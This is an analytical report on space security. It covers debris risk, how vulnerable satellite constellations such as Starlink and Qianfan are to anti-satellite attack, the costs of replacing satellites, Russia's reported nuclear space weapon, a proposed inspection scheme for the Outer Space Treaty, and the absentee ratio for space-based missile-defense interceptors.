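Debris is a much smaller danger to a rocket leaving Earth, because the rocket spends only minutes in LEO. Moorhouse estimated the current risk by multiplying three numbers. The first is the flux of lethal debris, which Moorhouse inferred from how often debris disables satellites: about 10⁻¹¹ hits per square meter per second. The rocket presents about 100 square meters and takes about 500 seconds to cross 1,000 km of LEO at 2 km/s, so

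10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is one lethal hit in two million launches. It may be an overestimate, because Moorhouse assumed that an average satellite exposes only 1 square meter to debris. If satellites are larger, the same number of observed hits implies a lower flux.

Moorhouse then considered a very bad cascade, in which far more mass is in orbit than today and collisions grind much of it into the most dangerous sizes, making the crossing 500,000 times as risky. A rocket would take an average of 0.25 lethal hits, and its chance of getting through would be e^(−0.25), or about 78 percent. Each successful departure would therefore require about 1.28 launches on average.

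Satellites would do far worse than departing rockets in the same debris. A typical satellite would take about 100 lethal hits a year, so it would last around four days without better protection. Nobody could run a constellation that way, but a country could still send robotic cargo to the Moon if it accepted losing about a fifth of its rockets. It would be less willing to send people. The estimate is rough, and Moorhouse is unsure how large the fragments would be after a cascade, but the difference in exposure is so large that the comparison does not depend on precise figures.

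### Could a first mover close the door behind it?

A state might create debris on purpose. Moorhouse considers a power that first builds a self-sustaining industrial base beyond Earth and then makes low Earth orbit impassable so that nobody can follow. If this could work, rivals would have a reason to attack before the base was finished.

The plan would be hard to hide, because other states can see rocket launches and a campaign large enough to obstruct everyone's rockets would stand out. Moorhouse suspects that hiding a destructive device in an ordinary payload would currently be too easy, but payload inspections would make it harder. Launch companies already check what they carry, mainly to protect their own rockets, and governments could agree to inspections like the ones the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear sites. Inspectors would need access to government launches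 too, since company checks offer little protection against a state that launches its own rockets.

Other states would also resist. Launch sites are large, fixed and easy to damage, so rivals could interrupt the campaign. They could also launch their own spacecraft before debris blocked the way, and these would only need to be good enough to delay the first mover. A power strong enough to defeat all this opposition would already dominate Earth and would have little need for the debris.

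Even if the attempt went ahead, shielding would help the rockets more than it helps satellites that stay in orbit for years. The usual design, a Whipple shield, puts a thin sheet some distance in front of the main wall. A fast particle breaks up when it hits the sheet, and the fragments spread out before they reach the wall. Stopping nine in ten lethal particles cuts the expected number of lethal hits tenfold. Sending more rockets is much less efficient, because the number needed for one success rises exponentially with the expected hits. Some materials might defeat such shields, however. Drag would also keep removing the debris, so the state would have to keep replacing it while everyone else tried to stop them.

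Moorhouse concludes that sealing off space is unlikely to work, and is more worried about a state that threatens to wreck low Earth orbit for leverage. A power that trades with the rest of the world would lose a lot by doing that, but an isolated state such as North Korea would lose less. A first mover could also gain its advantage simply by outgrowing its rivals.

### Debris as a deterrent

In the rough model of first strikes, where a government attacks if g + ps > c, debris deters by raising c, the amount the attacker expects to lose by attacking. The increase depends on how many satellites the attacker owns in the affected orbits. Suppose a war destroyed 50 satellites, each leaving debris like that from India's test. Scaling up Thiele and Boley's main result gives about 16 hits by fragments over 1 cm in a fleet of 65,000. An attacker that owned a tenth of that fleet would expect one or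 two of those hits, while an attacker with hardly any satellites in it would expect almost none. Other countries would suffer the rest of the damage, which would restrain the attacker only if the attacker cared about those countries or feared their response.

At higher altitudes, debris could do enough harm to change a government's decision to strike. The government in the first example, with g = 2, s = 4 and c = 5, strikes if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 75 percent. If it expects debris to do 2 units of harm to its own satellites, c rises to 7. The left side is at most 6, so the government never strikes first.

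But that harm could take decades to develop, and a war may be over in weeks. A government that fears losing the war might give damage in 2060 a tenth of its full weight. Debris would then add only 0.2 to c, and the government would strike if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 80 percent. In a crisis, near-term effects, such as constantly moving satellites to avoid debris or danger to its own astronauts, are more likely to restrain it. After Russia's 2021 test, the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter, and the debris also endangered China's Tiangong station.

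Fear of debris does not restrain governments from jamming or dazzling satellites, and may encourage them to do so by making missiles look worse. A government can also limit debris by attacking only satellites in very low orbits.

We can learn little about GEO from models of LEO, because GEO has no air to clear fragments away. García-Pelayo and colleagues list two suspected collisions near or above GEO in January 2026, one involving a retired Russian Luch satellite. Any state that uses GEO has a lasting interest in keeping it clean, but this interest would not discourage it from towing a rival's satellites away.

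More industry in low Earth orbit would do more to restrain rivals if they shared in it, but would do little to restrain a rival that owned few of the satellites.

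## Calculations of how vulnerable small fleets and large constellations are

Debris from an attack harms everyone who uses the orbit. A government deciding whether to strike first also wants to know how many of its rival's satellites it could disable and how soon the rival could replace them. Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates, which differ greatly between a fleet of ten satellites and a constellation of ten thousand.

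In *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*, Burdette (2025), a political scientist at RAND, judges a campaign against satellites by its capability, capacity and tempo. Capability is whether a weapon can reach and damage a given type of satellite. Capacity is how many satellites the attacker's stock of weapons could hit, and tempo is how fast the attacker can hit them. Burdette thinks pessimists overlook capacity and tempo because they focus on single satellites, a point Townsend also made.

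### Ten satellites and ten thousand

In the earlier example, an attacker fires two missiles at each of ten satellites, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of hitting. A satellite survives only if both missiles miss, so each satellite has a 96 percent chance of being destroyed. The attacker destroys all ten in about 66 percent of attempts and leaves at most one in 94 percent. If the fleet needs most of its satellites to function, twenty missiles will very probably disable it.

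A hundred such missiles, each fired at a different satellite in a constellation of 10,000, would destroy about 80 satellites, or 0.8 percent. The total would fall between 72 and 88 about 95 percent of the time. Burdette notes that around eleven Starlink satellites are in view of Taiwan at any moment. Losing 0.8 percent of the constellation would lower that average by about a tenth of a satellite. Shooting only at the satellites above the battlefield would not help the attacker much, since others would take their place within minutes.

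Operators of large constellations already plan for losses. They commonly keep between two and ten spare satellites in each orbital plane, according to *Sustainability or Survivability* (2025), mainly because radiation damages lightly shielded electronics. The US Space Development Agency, which builds military constellations in LEO, plans for losses in war as well. Derek Tournear, then its director, told SpaceNews that the agency relies on having many satellites for resilience and expects to be able to lose some without losing any capability.

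Starlink is far larger than any other constellation. It had 5,143 satellites in orbit in November 2023 (Koplow, *Large Constellations of Small Satellites*) and 11,109 in the public catalog on October 26, 2026 (*Fuel as Identity*, 2026). It makes up about two-thirds of all active satellites (Space Daily, *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites*, 2026). The US agency that runs spy satellites had received more than 200 for its new reconnaissance constellation by early 2026 (Defense Magazine, *Surviving the First Strike*). China's commercial network Qianfan had 201 satellites in June 2026 (Ling, *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone*, 2026). China is also building a separate state network, which received its 26th group of satellites in September 2026 (Guo, *China launches 26th group of internet satellites*, Xinhua, 2026).

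The table applies the same 80 percent chance to fleets of different sizes.

| Fleet | Satellites | Shots | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small fleet | 10 | 20 | 96% |
| Qianfan (June 2026) | 201 | 100 | 40% |
| US reconnaissance constellation (early 2026) | Over 200 | 100 | Just under 40% |
| Starlink (October 2026) | 11,109 | 100 | 0.7% |

A missile fired at Qianfan removes about 55 times as large a share of the fleet as one fired at Starlink, though both are called megaconstellations. Much of what analysts write about the safety of large constellations currently applies only to Starlink.

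### Dodging, decoys and shared faults

The calculations so far assume that the satellites do nothing to protect themselves. Burdette points out that many satellites in LEO cannot maneuver quickly enough to use the few minutes' warning of a missile attack. A satellite in GEO would have hours of warning. If it dodges half of the shots that would otherwise hit it, each shot's chance of success drops from 80 to 40 percent. Two shots then destroy a satellite 64 percent of the time, and the chance of destroying all ten falls from 66 percent to about 1 percent. A moderate ability to dodge therefore helps a small fleet a great deal, as long as its owner needs only a few satellites to survive.

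Decoys force the attacker to spread its missiles across more targets. If each of the ten satellites has one convincing decoy, an attacker with twenty missiles has only one shot per object, and its chance of destroying every real satellite is about 11 percent. The attacker could restore its original odds with twenty more missiles, so decoys protect the satellites less when the attacker has plenty of missiles.

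The calculation also assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently. In a real arsenal, one design flaw or one bad set of tracking data could make every missile miss. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a flaw, and that otherwise each missile hits 89 percent of the time, so that the average is still 80 percent. The chance of destroying all ten satellites rises to about 79 percent, but the chance of starting a war without destroying any of them rises from about one in a hundred trillion to 10 percent. A government that has never fired its missiles in quantity cannot rule out a shared flaw, so it should be less confident in a disarming strike than it would be based on its test record alone.

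Shared faults are a greater danger to the defender, because thousands of identical satellites may run the same software. If an intruder has a 1 percent chance of disabling a whole constellation of 10,000 satellites, the expected loss is 100, more than the expected loss from a hundred missiles. Burdette notes that the difficulty of a cyberattack grows with the number of separate computer networks, not the number of satellites. An army that can switch between two unrelated providers, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, has only a 1 percent chance of losing both. Adding 5,000 satellites to one of those networks would not lower that chance.

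A fault shared across a constellation could also coincide with a release of debris. In *Resilience of LEO Constellations to Accidental and Intentional Fragmentation Events*, Sturza, Dankberg and Blount simulated the breakup of three Starlink satellites at 550 km just as every satellite in a planned second generation of 29,988 lost the ability to maneuver. In 95 percent of the trials, more than 250 catastrophic collisions followed within three years. The three work for Viasat, a Starlink competitor, and conclude that more satellites are not necessarily better.

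Even 400 collisions, each destroying two satellites, would remove under 3 percent of the fleet in three years, although smaller fragments would disable others. Both combined attacks in the simulations include the three breakups, so it is unclear how many of the collisions would have happened without the breakups. In a war lasting weeks, whether the fault also stopped the satellites from carrying traffic would matter much more than the collisions.

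### What an interceptor and a replacement cost

Townsend's 2020 claim that "the bullet is always cheaper than the target" was true of the satellites that armed forces used to buy. The American KH-9, a Cold War spy satellite, weighed 13,600 kg, while an interceptor may weigh as little as a dozen kilograms. Planet's smallest imaging satellites weigh 5 kg, less than such an interceptor.

Van Son's *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* compares the cost of putting a Starlink satellite in orbit with the cost of shooting it down. Starlink had 3,271 satellites at the time. A $67 million rocket carried about 50 satellites that cost up to $500,000 each to build, which comes to $1.84 million per satellite in orbit. An American SM-3 interceptor cost about $9.5 million, roughly five times as much.

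Starlink satellites have since become heavier, and the Falcon 9 that took the constellation past 11,000 carried only 24. At the same launch price, each satellite costs $2.8 million to launch. Burdette puts the total cost of a 730 kg Starlink satellite at $5.55 million, of which about $0.8 million is for the satellite itself and the rest is for launch, at the $6,500 per kilogram that SpaceX charges customers who share a rocket. A replacement therefore costs between $3.6 million and $5.55 million, depending on the launch price used. SpaceX's own costs are probably lower than the prices it charges others.

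Burdette estimates that a Chinese anti-satellite missile costs between $5 million and $11 million, based on similar ballistic missiles. If 80 percent of them hit, each satellite destroyed costs the attacker between $6.25 million and $13.75 million, or 1.1 to 3.8 times as much as the defender spends. By contrast, using two missiles against a $500 million satellite would cost the attacker only 2 to 4 percent of what the defender loses.

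Cheaper weapons could reverse the ratio for small satellites. Burdette mentions that China might one day launch salvos of small interceptors from high-altitude aircraft. If each interceptor cost $1 million, destroying a Starlink satellite would cost $1.25 million, well below the price of a replacement. A weapon that can attack several satellites in turn might also be cheaper per target. *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Hathaway, Babin and Gensler, 2025) notes that China has simulated approaching Starlink satellites in orbit.

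Prices matter most in a long competition, when each side decides what to build. Once a war has begun, the missiles are already paid for, so their number matters instead of their price. Outsiders do not know how many missiles China has, but Burdette thinks its stock is unlikely to have kept up with the growth in the number of satellites.

### Replacement as a race

Replacement is a race between launches and losses. If an owner launches R satellites a day and an attacker fires S shots a day, each with a chance k of success, the fleet changes by

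R − kS

satellites a day. It shrinks only if kS is larger than R.

Starlink's growth gives a rough value for R. Starlink had more than 7,600 satellites in July 2025, according to *Why the United States Should Not Fear a Space Pearl Harbor* (Burdette, 2025). It added about 230 a month over the next 15 months, or 7.7 a day. At 24 satellites per rocket, that is about ten launches a month, not counting any that replaced retired satellites. By June 2026, SpaceX had launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined, according to *Launch monster* (Wall, 2026).

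The table shows how long it would take to destroy half of Starlink if 80 percent of shots succeed.

| Shots a day | Time to halve the fleet with no launches | Time with 7.7 launched a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 months | About 50 years |
| 30 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 11 weeks |

Ten shots a day would barely outpace the replacement launches. A hundred a day would overwhelm them, and replacement would gain the defender only about a week. The fleet's size is the best protection against such a fast attack. Even if the defender launched no replacements, halving the fleet would take nearly 7,000 missiles, however fast they were fired, and they would cost $35 billion to $76 billion at Burdette's prices. For comparison, the US military's goal in 1976 was to be able to intercept six to ten Soviet satellites in a week.

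Halving the fleet is an arbitrary benchmark, since nobody has published how many satellites Starlink could lose before users noticed. Burdette thinks significantly degrading the network would probably take at least hundreds of strikes over several months. This minimum looks low, because even 500 shots would now destroy less than 4 percent of the fleet.

The launch rate is also a peacetime average, and it can change suddenly. *A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026) reported that in November 2026, for the first time in four years, no Falcon 9 carried Starlink satellites. New satellites also need time to climb to their working orbits. *Fuel as Identity* excluded 1,241 of the 11,109 satellites in the October catalog, or 11 percent, because they were climbing, descending or drifting.

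China launches rockets often but has put relatively few constellation satellites into orbit. ECNS's *China successfully launches 11th group of Qianfan polar-orbit satellites* (2026) reports that a flight on June 4 was the 648th of the Long March series, China's main family of rockets. A flight on July 4 was the 655th, according to Global Times' *China launches new satellite group for commercial constellation* (2026). Seven flights in 30 days is a rate of about 85 a year, but these rockets also carry China's other satellites. Private companies add to the total. LandSpace put ten Qianfan satellites into orbit in September, according to Yicai Global's *LandSpace Launches 10 Satellites for China's Starlink-Like Project* (2026).

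If China devoted seven flights a month to Qianfan, with ten satellites on each, it could replace 70 satellites a month. A hundred missiles would destroy about 80, so China would need five weeks to restore the number in orbit, if it had the replacements ready.

A country can hardly replace large, specialized satellites as fast as an attacker destroys them, because each takes years to build. Burdette reports that the US military's record time from order to launch fell from 21 days in 2021 to 27 hours in 2023. A fast launch helps only if the satellite is already built, and few governments keep a spare billion-dollar satellite.

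### Ground stations and launch sites

An attacker that cannot destroy enough satellites may attack equipment on the ground instead. A constellation of thousands of satellites still depends on far fewer ground stations, data networks and launch sites. Jamming or hacking these can degrade the service with less risk of escalation than shooting down hundreds of satellites.

Ground stations matter less when satellites can pass data to one another by laser. *Fuel as Identity* modeled Starlink with each satellite linked to four neighbors and found 17,433 links that would keep a clear line of sight for a whole orbit. If a region lost its ground station, its traffic could then reach the ground through a station elsewhere. Losing the computers that manage the network is harder to work around, as the 2022 cyberattack on Viasat showed.

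Without launch sites, R falls to zero. In the table, this would turn a stalemate of decades into a defeat in two years against an attacker firing ten shots a day, but would make almost no difference against one firing a hundred. An attacker with a small arsenal therefore has more reason to go after launch sites than one with a large arsenal. However, bombing them means attacking the rival's home territory, which is likely to bring a stronger response than destroying an uncrewed satellite. Sabotage and hacking are more ambiguous and could delay launches without an open attack.

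### Rivals that depend on space equally, and rivals that do not

Recent scholarship on megaconstellations concludes that their effect on first-strike stability depends on how much each rival relies on space. Large constellations should make a first strike less tempting between two states that rely on space about equally, because a limited attack would achieve little and debris from a massive one would fill orbits that the attacker also needs. The same constellations may be dangerous when one state relies on space less than the other. If missiles and jammers no longer work well enough against them, the state with less to lose in orbit has more reason to consider a weapon that destroys satellites indiscriminately.

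In the rough model from earlier sections, a government strikes when g + ps > c. Against a constellation that loses less than 1 percent of its satellites to a hundred missiles, g is close to zero. If both sides have such constellations, s is also close to zero, and neither has much reason to strike even if it expects an attack.

An indiscriminate weapon, such as a nuclear explosion in orbit, removes the term ps from the calculation, because striking first no longer saves the attacker's own satellites. The attacker then gains only if g is larger than c. Suppose that blinding the rival is worth 4 and that the attacker would lose 3 to retaliation. A state that would also lose 5 by destroying its own satellites would lose 8 in total and so holds back, while a state that would lose only 0.5 that way would lose 3.5 in total and come out ahead.

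The result depends heavily on the harm assumed from retaliation, and a value of 3 may be far too low for a nuclear explosion that damaged the satellites of dozens of countries. The rival could also retaliate on Earth, where a state with few satellites has as much to lose as any other. The argument is more convincing as a reason a weaker state might build such a weapon, or threaten to use it, than as a reason it would actually use it.

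Burdette measures a state's dependence on space by how well its forces could fight without satellites, rather than by how many it owns. In a war over Taiwan, the most important American task would be to sink the ships carrying Chinese troops. Submarines can find and attack ships near Taiwan with their own sensors. RAND estimated in 2017 that two submarine patrols could sink five transports a day, which would remove half of China's 78 military transports in eight days. China's defenses have improved since then, and attacks from longer range would rely much more on satellites. Still, the more the United States invests in forces that can fight without satellites, the less China would gain by attacking American satellites.

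China is becoming more dependent on space. According to Burdette, it had 36 satellites in 2010 and more than 1,000 in 2024, including almost 500 for intelligence and reconnaissance. RAND researchers who studied Chinese military writing on Starlink found that China is responding partly by building its own large constellation. If this continues, the United States and China will look more like the equally dependent pair, at least in wars far from China's coast.

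If only the United States succeeded in building large constellations, however, all of its rivalries would be unequal, and even China might see more reason to threaten destructive attacks. Space could therefore become less stable, even though American satellites would be harder to disable. Other countries' plans suggest that they will catch up. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) lists 14 constellations that operators have deployed or plan to deploy in LEO, with a median size of 6,527 satellites, but many of these constellations are still mostly plans.

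Even between equals, stability depends on what governments believe. Burdette warns that some in the Chinese military may still think they could win a war by denying the enemy the use of space. An official who believes this would estimate g to be much higher than the calculations justify.

### The small fleets that remain

A large constellation in LEO protects only the services it provides. The United States had 25 military missile-warning satellites and 32 military navigation satellites in 2024, according to the figures Burdette uses. Commercial companies offer good substitutes for military communications and imagery, but much weaker ones for GPS, partly because the government provides GPS for free, which leaves little market for competitors.

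For now, high orbits protect these fleets better than numbers do. China has no proven missile that can reach them, and Burdette counts fewer than a dozen Chinese satellites that have shown the maneuvers most useful for an attack from orbit. Each would also work slowly. Shijian-21 took four to six days to move a dead satellite out of GEO. At five days per satellite, one spacecraft would need about seven weeks to deal with ten in turn, while ten spacecraft already parked beside their targets could attack them all at once. In GEO, the number of attackers in position before a war therefore matters more than the speed of any one of them.

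The United States plans to move some of this work to larger fleets. The Space Development Agency's program, as announced by early 2025, included at least 489 satellites for communications, missile tracking and experiments. Supply-chain problems have delayed it, and until it is complete the military will rely more on commercial companies.

### How much of Starlink's record belongs to SpaceX

Starlink's performance in Ukraine is the main practical evidence that large constellations are hard to disable. That success came partly from having many satellites, which any large constellation would share, and partly from SpaceX's quick software fixes and its ability to build satellites in bulk and launch them on its own reusable rockets. Nobody has been able to separate the two effects, because no other constellation of that size has been through a war.

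Russia never destroyed any Starlink satellites, so the war tested SpaceX's engineers much more than it tested the advantage of having many satellites. The argument that a large constellation can survive missile attacks still relies on calculations, which should apply to any constellation of Starlink's size, whoever runs it. Other operators' constellations are less likely to match Starlink's resistance to jamming and hacking. Burdette expects cybersecurity to vary between companies, some of which underinvest in it to save money.

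The ability to replace lost satellites is the advantage least likely to carry over. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, argues that a shortage of launches, rather than of money or radio spectrum, now limits every constellation, and that the whole industry's schedule depends on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. Canales consults for the industry, but Qianfan's slow growth also suggests a shortage of launches. An operator that has to wait for a rocket in peacetime could not count on replacing its losses during a war.

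## Nuclear weapons, missile warning and missile defense in space

A conflict in orbit could become nuclear in three ways. The most direct is a nuclear attack on a constellation as large as Starlink, because a single nuclear explosion could disable much of it, while a hundred conventional missiles would destroy only a small fraction of it. Less directly, an attack on the satellites that detect missile launches could convince their owner that a nuclear strike is coming, and interceptors in orbit could convince a nuclear power that its own missiles would no longer get through.

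### What a nuclear explosion does to satellites

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The test damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or launched in the following weeks, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026). The explosion left a belt of radiation around Earth that could harm satellites launched afterward.

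The immediate damage comes mostly from X-rays, which travel in straight lines and so reach only the satellites in view. Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, estimates that the immediate effects of one explosion would reach about 20 percent of low Earth orbit. Geometry gives a similar figure, since an explosion 1,000 km up has a clear line to about a fifth of the satellites at 550 km and Earth shields the rest. X-rays also weaken with the square of distance, so many of the satellites in view might survive.

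The slower damage comes from electrons emitted by the bomb's radioactive debris. Earth's magnetic field traps these electrons, which drift around the planet and soon form a belt. Every satellite that crosses the belt absorbs radiation, whoever owns it. A satellite at 500 km normally absorbs 4 to 20 gray a year, depending on its shielding, or 20 to 100 gray over a typical five-year mission. If a new belt added 1 gray a day, the satellite would absorb that lifetime dose in 20 to 100 days.

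Nobody can reliably predict how strong such a belt would be. Huber notes that American damage calculations have historically included only the effects that analysts could model with confidence. An attacker would have the same difficulty, so a government that wants to blind its enemy on the first day of an invasion could count only on the prompt effects. The belt would harm satellites unpredictably for long afterward. William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear nonproliferation center, told Newsweek that a Russian detonation would probably destroy Russia's own constellations and China's too. As the calculations for large constellations showed, such a weapon mainly suits a state with little to lose in orbit.

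### What is known about Russia's program

In early 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which unnamed officials described as nuclear-capable (Cook 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Much of the public speculation since then has been about Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022. It flies near the upper edge of low Earth orbit, where natural radiation is strong and few other satellites operate. *Moscow Storage Wars* (Lewis and Stein 2026) describes it as a dummy that tested the systems needed to keep a nuclear weapon in that orbit.

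The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported in November 2026 that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon and could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of other satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On November 23, three German news organizations reported Western intelligence warnings that Russia had kept a fully built nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days of early November.

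The German reporting leaves it unclear how confident the intelligence agencies were. Jeffrey Lewis (2026) points out in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* that the stories variously describe Russia as able to launch, intending to launch and apparently planning to launch, which are different judgments. Lewis and Stein believe that the warnings are circulating within NATO, but find it odd that Russia would leave a finished satellite in storage for years, possibly with its warhead attached. The Kremlin's spokesman said the claims were hardly worth taking seriously. Cole (2026) reports in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear weapons, told Newsweek that a detonation was possible but that there was no evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit. The claim that a development program exists is therefore much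 better supported than the claim that a launch is imminent, which rests on a leak.

Russia could explode a nuclear weapon in space using a rocket launched from the ground, as the United States did in a 1962 test. Huber suggests that keeping the weapon in orbit could become attractive to a state whose rival has effective missile defenses. An orbiting weapon would also remove the warning that a rocket launch gives. But it would follow a predictable path, and a rival would be tempted to remove it in a crisis. Lewis and Stein discuss whether the United States should try to capture Sputnik-S with an X-37 spaceplane. If Russia had built the weapon to explode when disturbed, the attempt would set it off.

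### A treaty without inspections

Russia is a party to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which commits its members in Article IV not "to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The article also bans other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but it does not ban other kinds of weapons there or cover nuclear missiles that only pass through space. A separate 1963 treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space.

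In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained. Russia argued that the Council should call for keeping every kind of weapon out of space, which would also have constrained American missile defense.

The Outer Space Treaty has no inspection system. Its negotiators knew of no way to inspect a satellite in orbit, and inspections before launch would have exposed secret reconnaissance satellites. Huber calculates that 40 percent of launch attempts in the year before the treaty opened for signature carried such satellites, compared with 5 percent today. Inspections before launch would now expose secret satellites on a much smaller share of launches, though those secrets may be just as sensitive.

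In October 2026 Huber proposed a way to check satellites in orbit for nuclear weapons. An inspector satellite would fire short pulses of gamma rays at its target and count the neutrons that reach its detector. Gamma rays of about 16 million electronvolts can split uranium and plutonium nuclei, which then release neutrons. Ordinary satellite parts also release neutrons under the beam, but almost all of those neutrons are fast. In a warhead, the high explosive around the core slows many neutrons down, so an excess of slow neutrons suggests that the satellite carries a warhead.

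Timing helps separate the signal from the beam's own reflection. At a distance of 1 km, the reflected flash arrives after about 7 microseconds, and a typical neutron from a split nucleus after about 51. If the result is suspicious, a second inspection looks for gamma rays that continue for about a millisecond. A nearly critical mass of bomb material emits them because its neutrons keep splitting more nuclei. The gamma rays from a harmless lump of depleted uranium stop within about 10 microseconds.

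Huber simulated a search for one warhead hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. In the simulation, 69 inspector spacecraft that match their targets' orbits could check the whole constellation in five years, with a 90 percent chance of finding the warhead. Adding four simpler spacecraft that only fly past their targets could reduce the number of inspectors to 16. The inspection beam would give each satellite less than 1 percent of the radiation it naturally absorbs over five years.

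Checking a random tenth of the satellites would take only about 17 inspectors. Any given warhead then has a 10 percent chance of being in the sample and a 90 percent chance of detection if it is, or 9 percent overall. The chance of catching a state that hides five warheads is

1 − (1 − 0.09)⁵

or a little over 37 percent. Huber thinks this may be enough to deter cheating. But a state that wanted to threaten low Earth orbit might need only one warhead, and its risk of discovery would be just 9 percent. For this purpose the full search is much more useful than the sample.

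Even the full search has serious limits. No one has built a suitable laser that is fit for space, though experimenters have achieved most of the beam's properties separately. An inspector must come within about 3 km of its target, and often within 2 km, so the target could move away. The scheme therefore works only if states agree not to maneuver their satellites away during inspection. They would also need to inspect the inspecting spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can follow a satellite closely could be a weapon. Even then, a state could launch a warhead into part of the constellation after inspectors had finished with it.

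Cosmos 2553 is a different problem because everyone already knows which satellite to inspect. Huber cites a separate proposal by Areg Danagoulian to use the strong radiation in the satellite's orbit to test for a warhead. Huber's own performance figures do not apply in that orbit because the simulations leave out the charged particles trapped around Earth.

### Satellites that serve nuclear and conventional forces

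American missile-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and help defenses intercept them. The satellites that carry nuclear orders can also serve conventional forces. This overlap, called entanglement, gives an enemy a reason to attack parts of the nuclear command system during a conventional war.

In the 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, described how an attack on warning satellites could start an escalation that the attacker did not intend. Suppose China attacks American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defenses in the Pacific. The United States might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Even if it understood China's purpose, it might worry that losing more satellites would soon leave it unable to limit the damage from a later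 nuclear attack, and feel that it had to act before then. Each side might also fear that its nuclear forces would not survive if it waited.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons, which gives an attacker some reason to take the risk of nuclear escalation seriously. According to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), the Soviet Union and later Russia treated the destruction of American satellites as part of their broader nuclear war plans. An American president who saw Russia destroying satellites therefore could not assume that the war would stay conventional.

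Others reply that the risk of starting a nuclear war protects missile-warning satellites, because a sensible government will leave them alone. Separating nuclear from conventional systems, they argue, would only make the conventional ones safer to attack. In the rough model of first strikes, entanglement raises c, the harm that an attacker expects from retaliation and escalation.

Entanglement can make attacks on satellites less likely and still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose an enemy has a 20 percent chance of attacking satellites that serve only conventional forces, and such an attack has a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. The overall risk of nuclear use is 0.4 percent. Now suppose an attack on entangled satellites has a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. Entanglement then lowers the overall risk only if the enemy's fear of escalation brings the chance of attack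 below 2 percent. If the chance of attack falls only to 5 percent, the overall risk rises to 1 percent.

Deterrence also works only if the attacker understands the danger, and in Acton's scenarios the attacker does not. A Chinese officer trying to weaken a regional missile defense might see a warning satellite as just another sensor.

There is little evidence from real wars about whether attacks on missile warning systems lead to nuclear use. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one of the radars that warn Russia of nuclear missiles, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to see the damage as preparation for a nuclear strike than if the United States had attacked.

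The United States is moving missile warning from a few satellites in high orbits to many more in low and medium ones. This should weaken the main mechanism behind Acton's argument. A president can still see whether missiles are coming after losing ten of a hundred satellites, but perhaps not after losing five of ten. An enemy also has less reason to attack the satellites if it cannot blind the system.

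However, missiles that cannot reach GEO will be able to reach the new satellites in LEO. These satellites will also track both conventional and nuclear missiles, so the two roles will be even harder to separate. A nuclear explosion in LEO could create a belt of electrons that disables them along with everything else there, but the belt would probably do little harm to warning satellites in GEO, which fly far above it. Keeping some warning satellites in high orbits would prevent one weapon from destroying both the communications constellations and the ability to detect any attack that follows.

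### Why most interceptors are out of position

Golden Dome, the American missile-defense program that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit. They would hit long-range missiles during the boost phase, while the engines are still burning. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), this phase lasts three to five minutes for current missiles. An interceptor that arrives later may have to find the warhead among decoys.

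Satellites in low orbits circle Earth constantly, so most interceptors are too far away when any particular missile takes off. An interceptor that gains speed V and has time T to reach the missile can cover a circle of radius VT. Dividing the area of that circle by Earth's surface area gives the approximate share of interceptors within reach:

π(VT)² ÷ 4πR² = (VT)² ÷ 4R²

where R is Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The number that must be in orbit for each one within reach is the inverse of this share, which specialists call the absentee ratio.

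The table uses assumptions from *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), which treats 4 km/s as the most feasible speed. One of the paper's cases allows 45 seconds to detect the missile and decide to fire. The last missile in the table is a hypothetical design that the physicist Richard Garwin described in 1990.

| Missile | Engine burn | Time left for the interceptor | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in reach |
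|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 289 s | 244 s | 976 km | About 170 |
| Russian Topol (solid fuel) | 180 s | 135 s | 540 km | About 560 |
| Fast-burning solid-fuel missile | 100 s | 55 s | 220 km | About 3,350 |

These figures favor the defense because they are based on interceptors that reach full speed instantly. A defender that can ignore launches from high latitudes would need somewhat fewer interceptors, because it could concentrate them over a smaller area.

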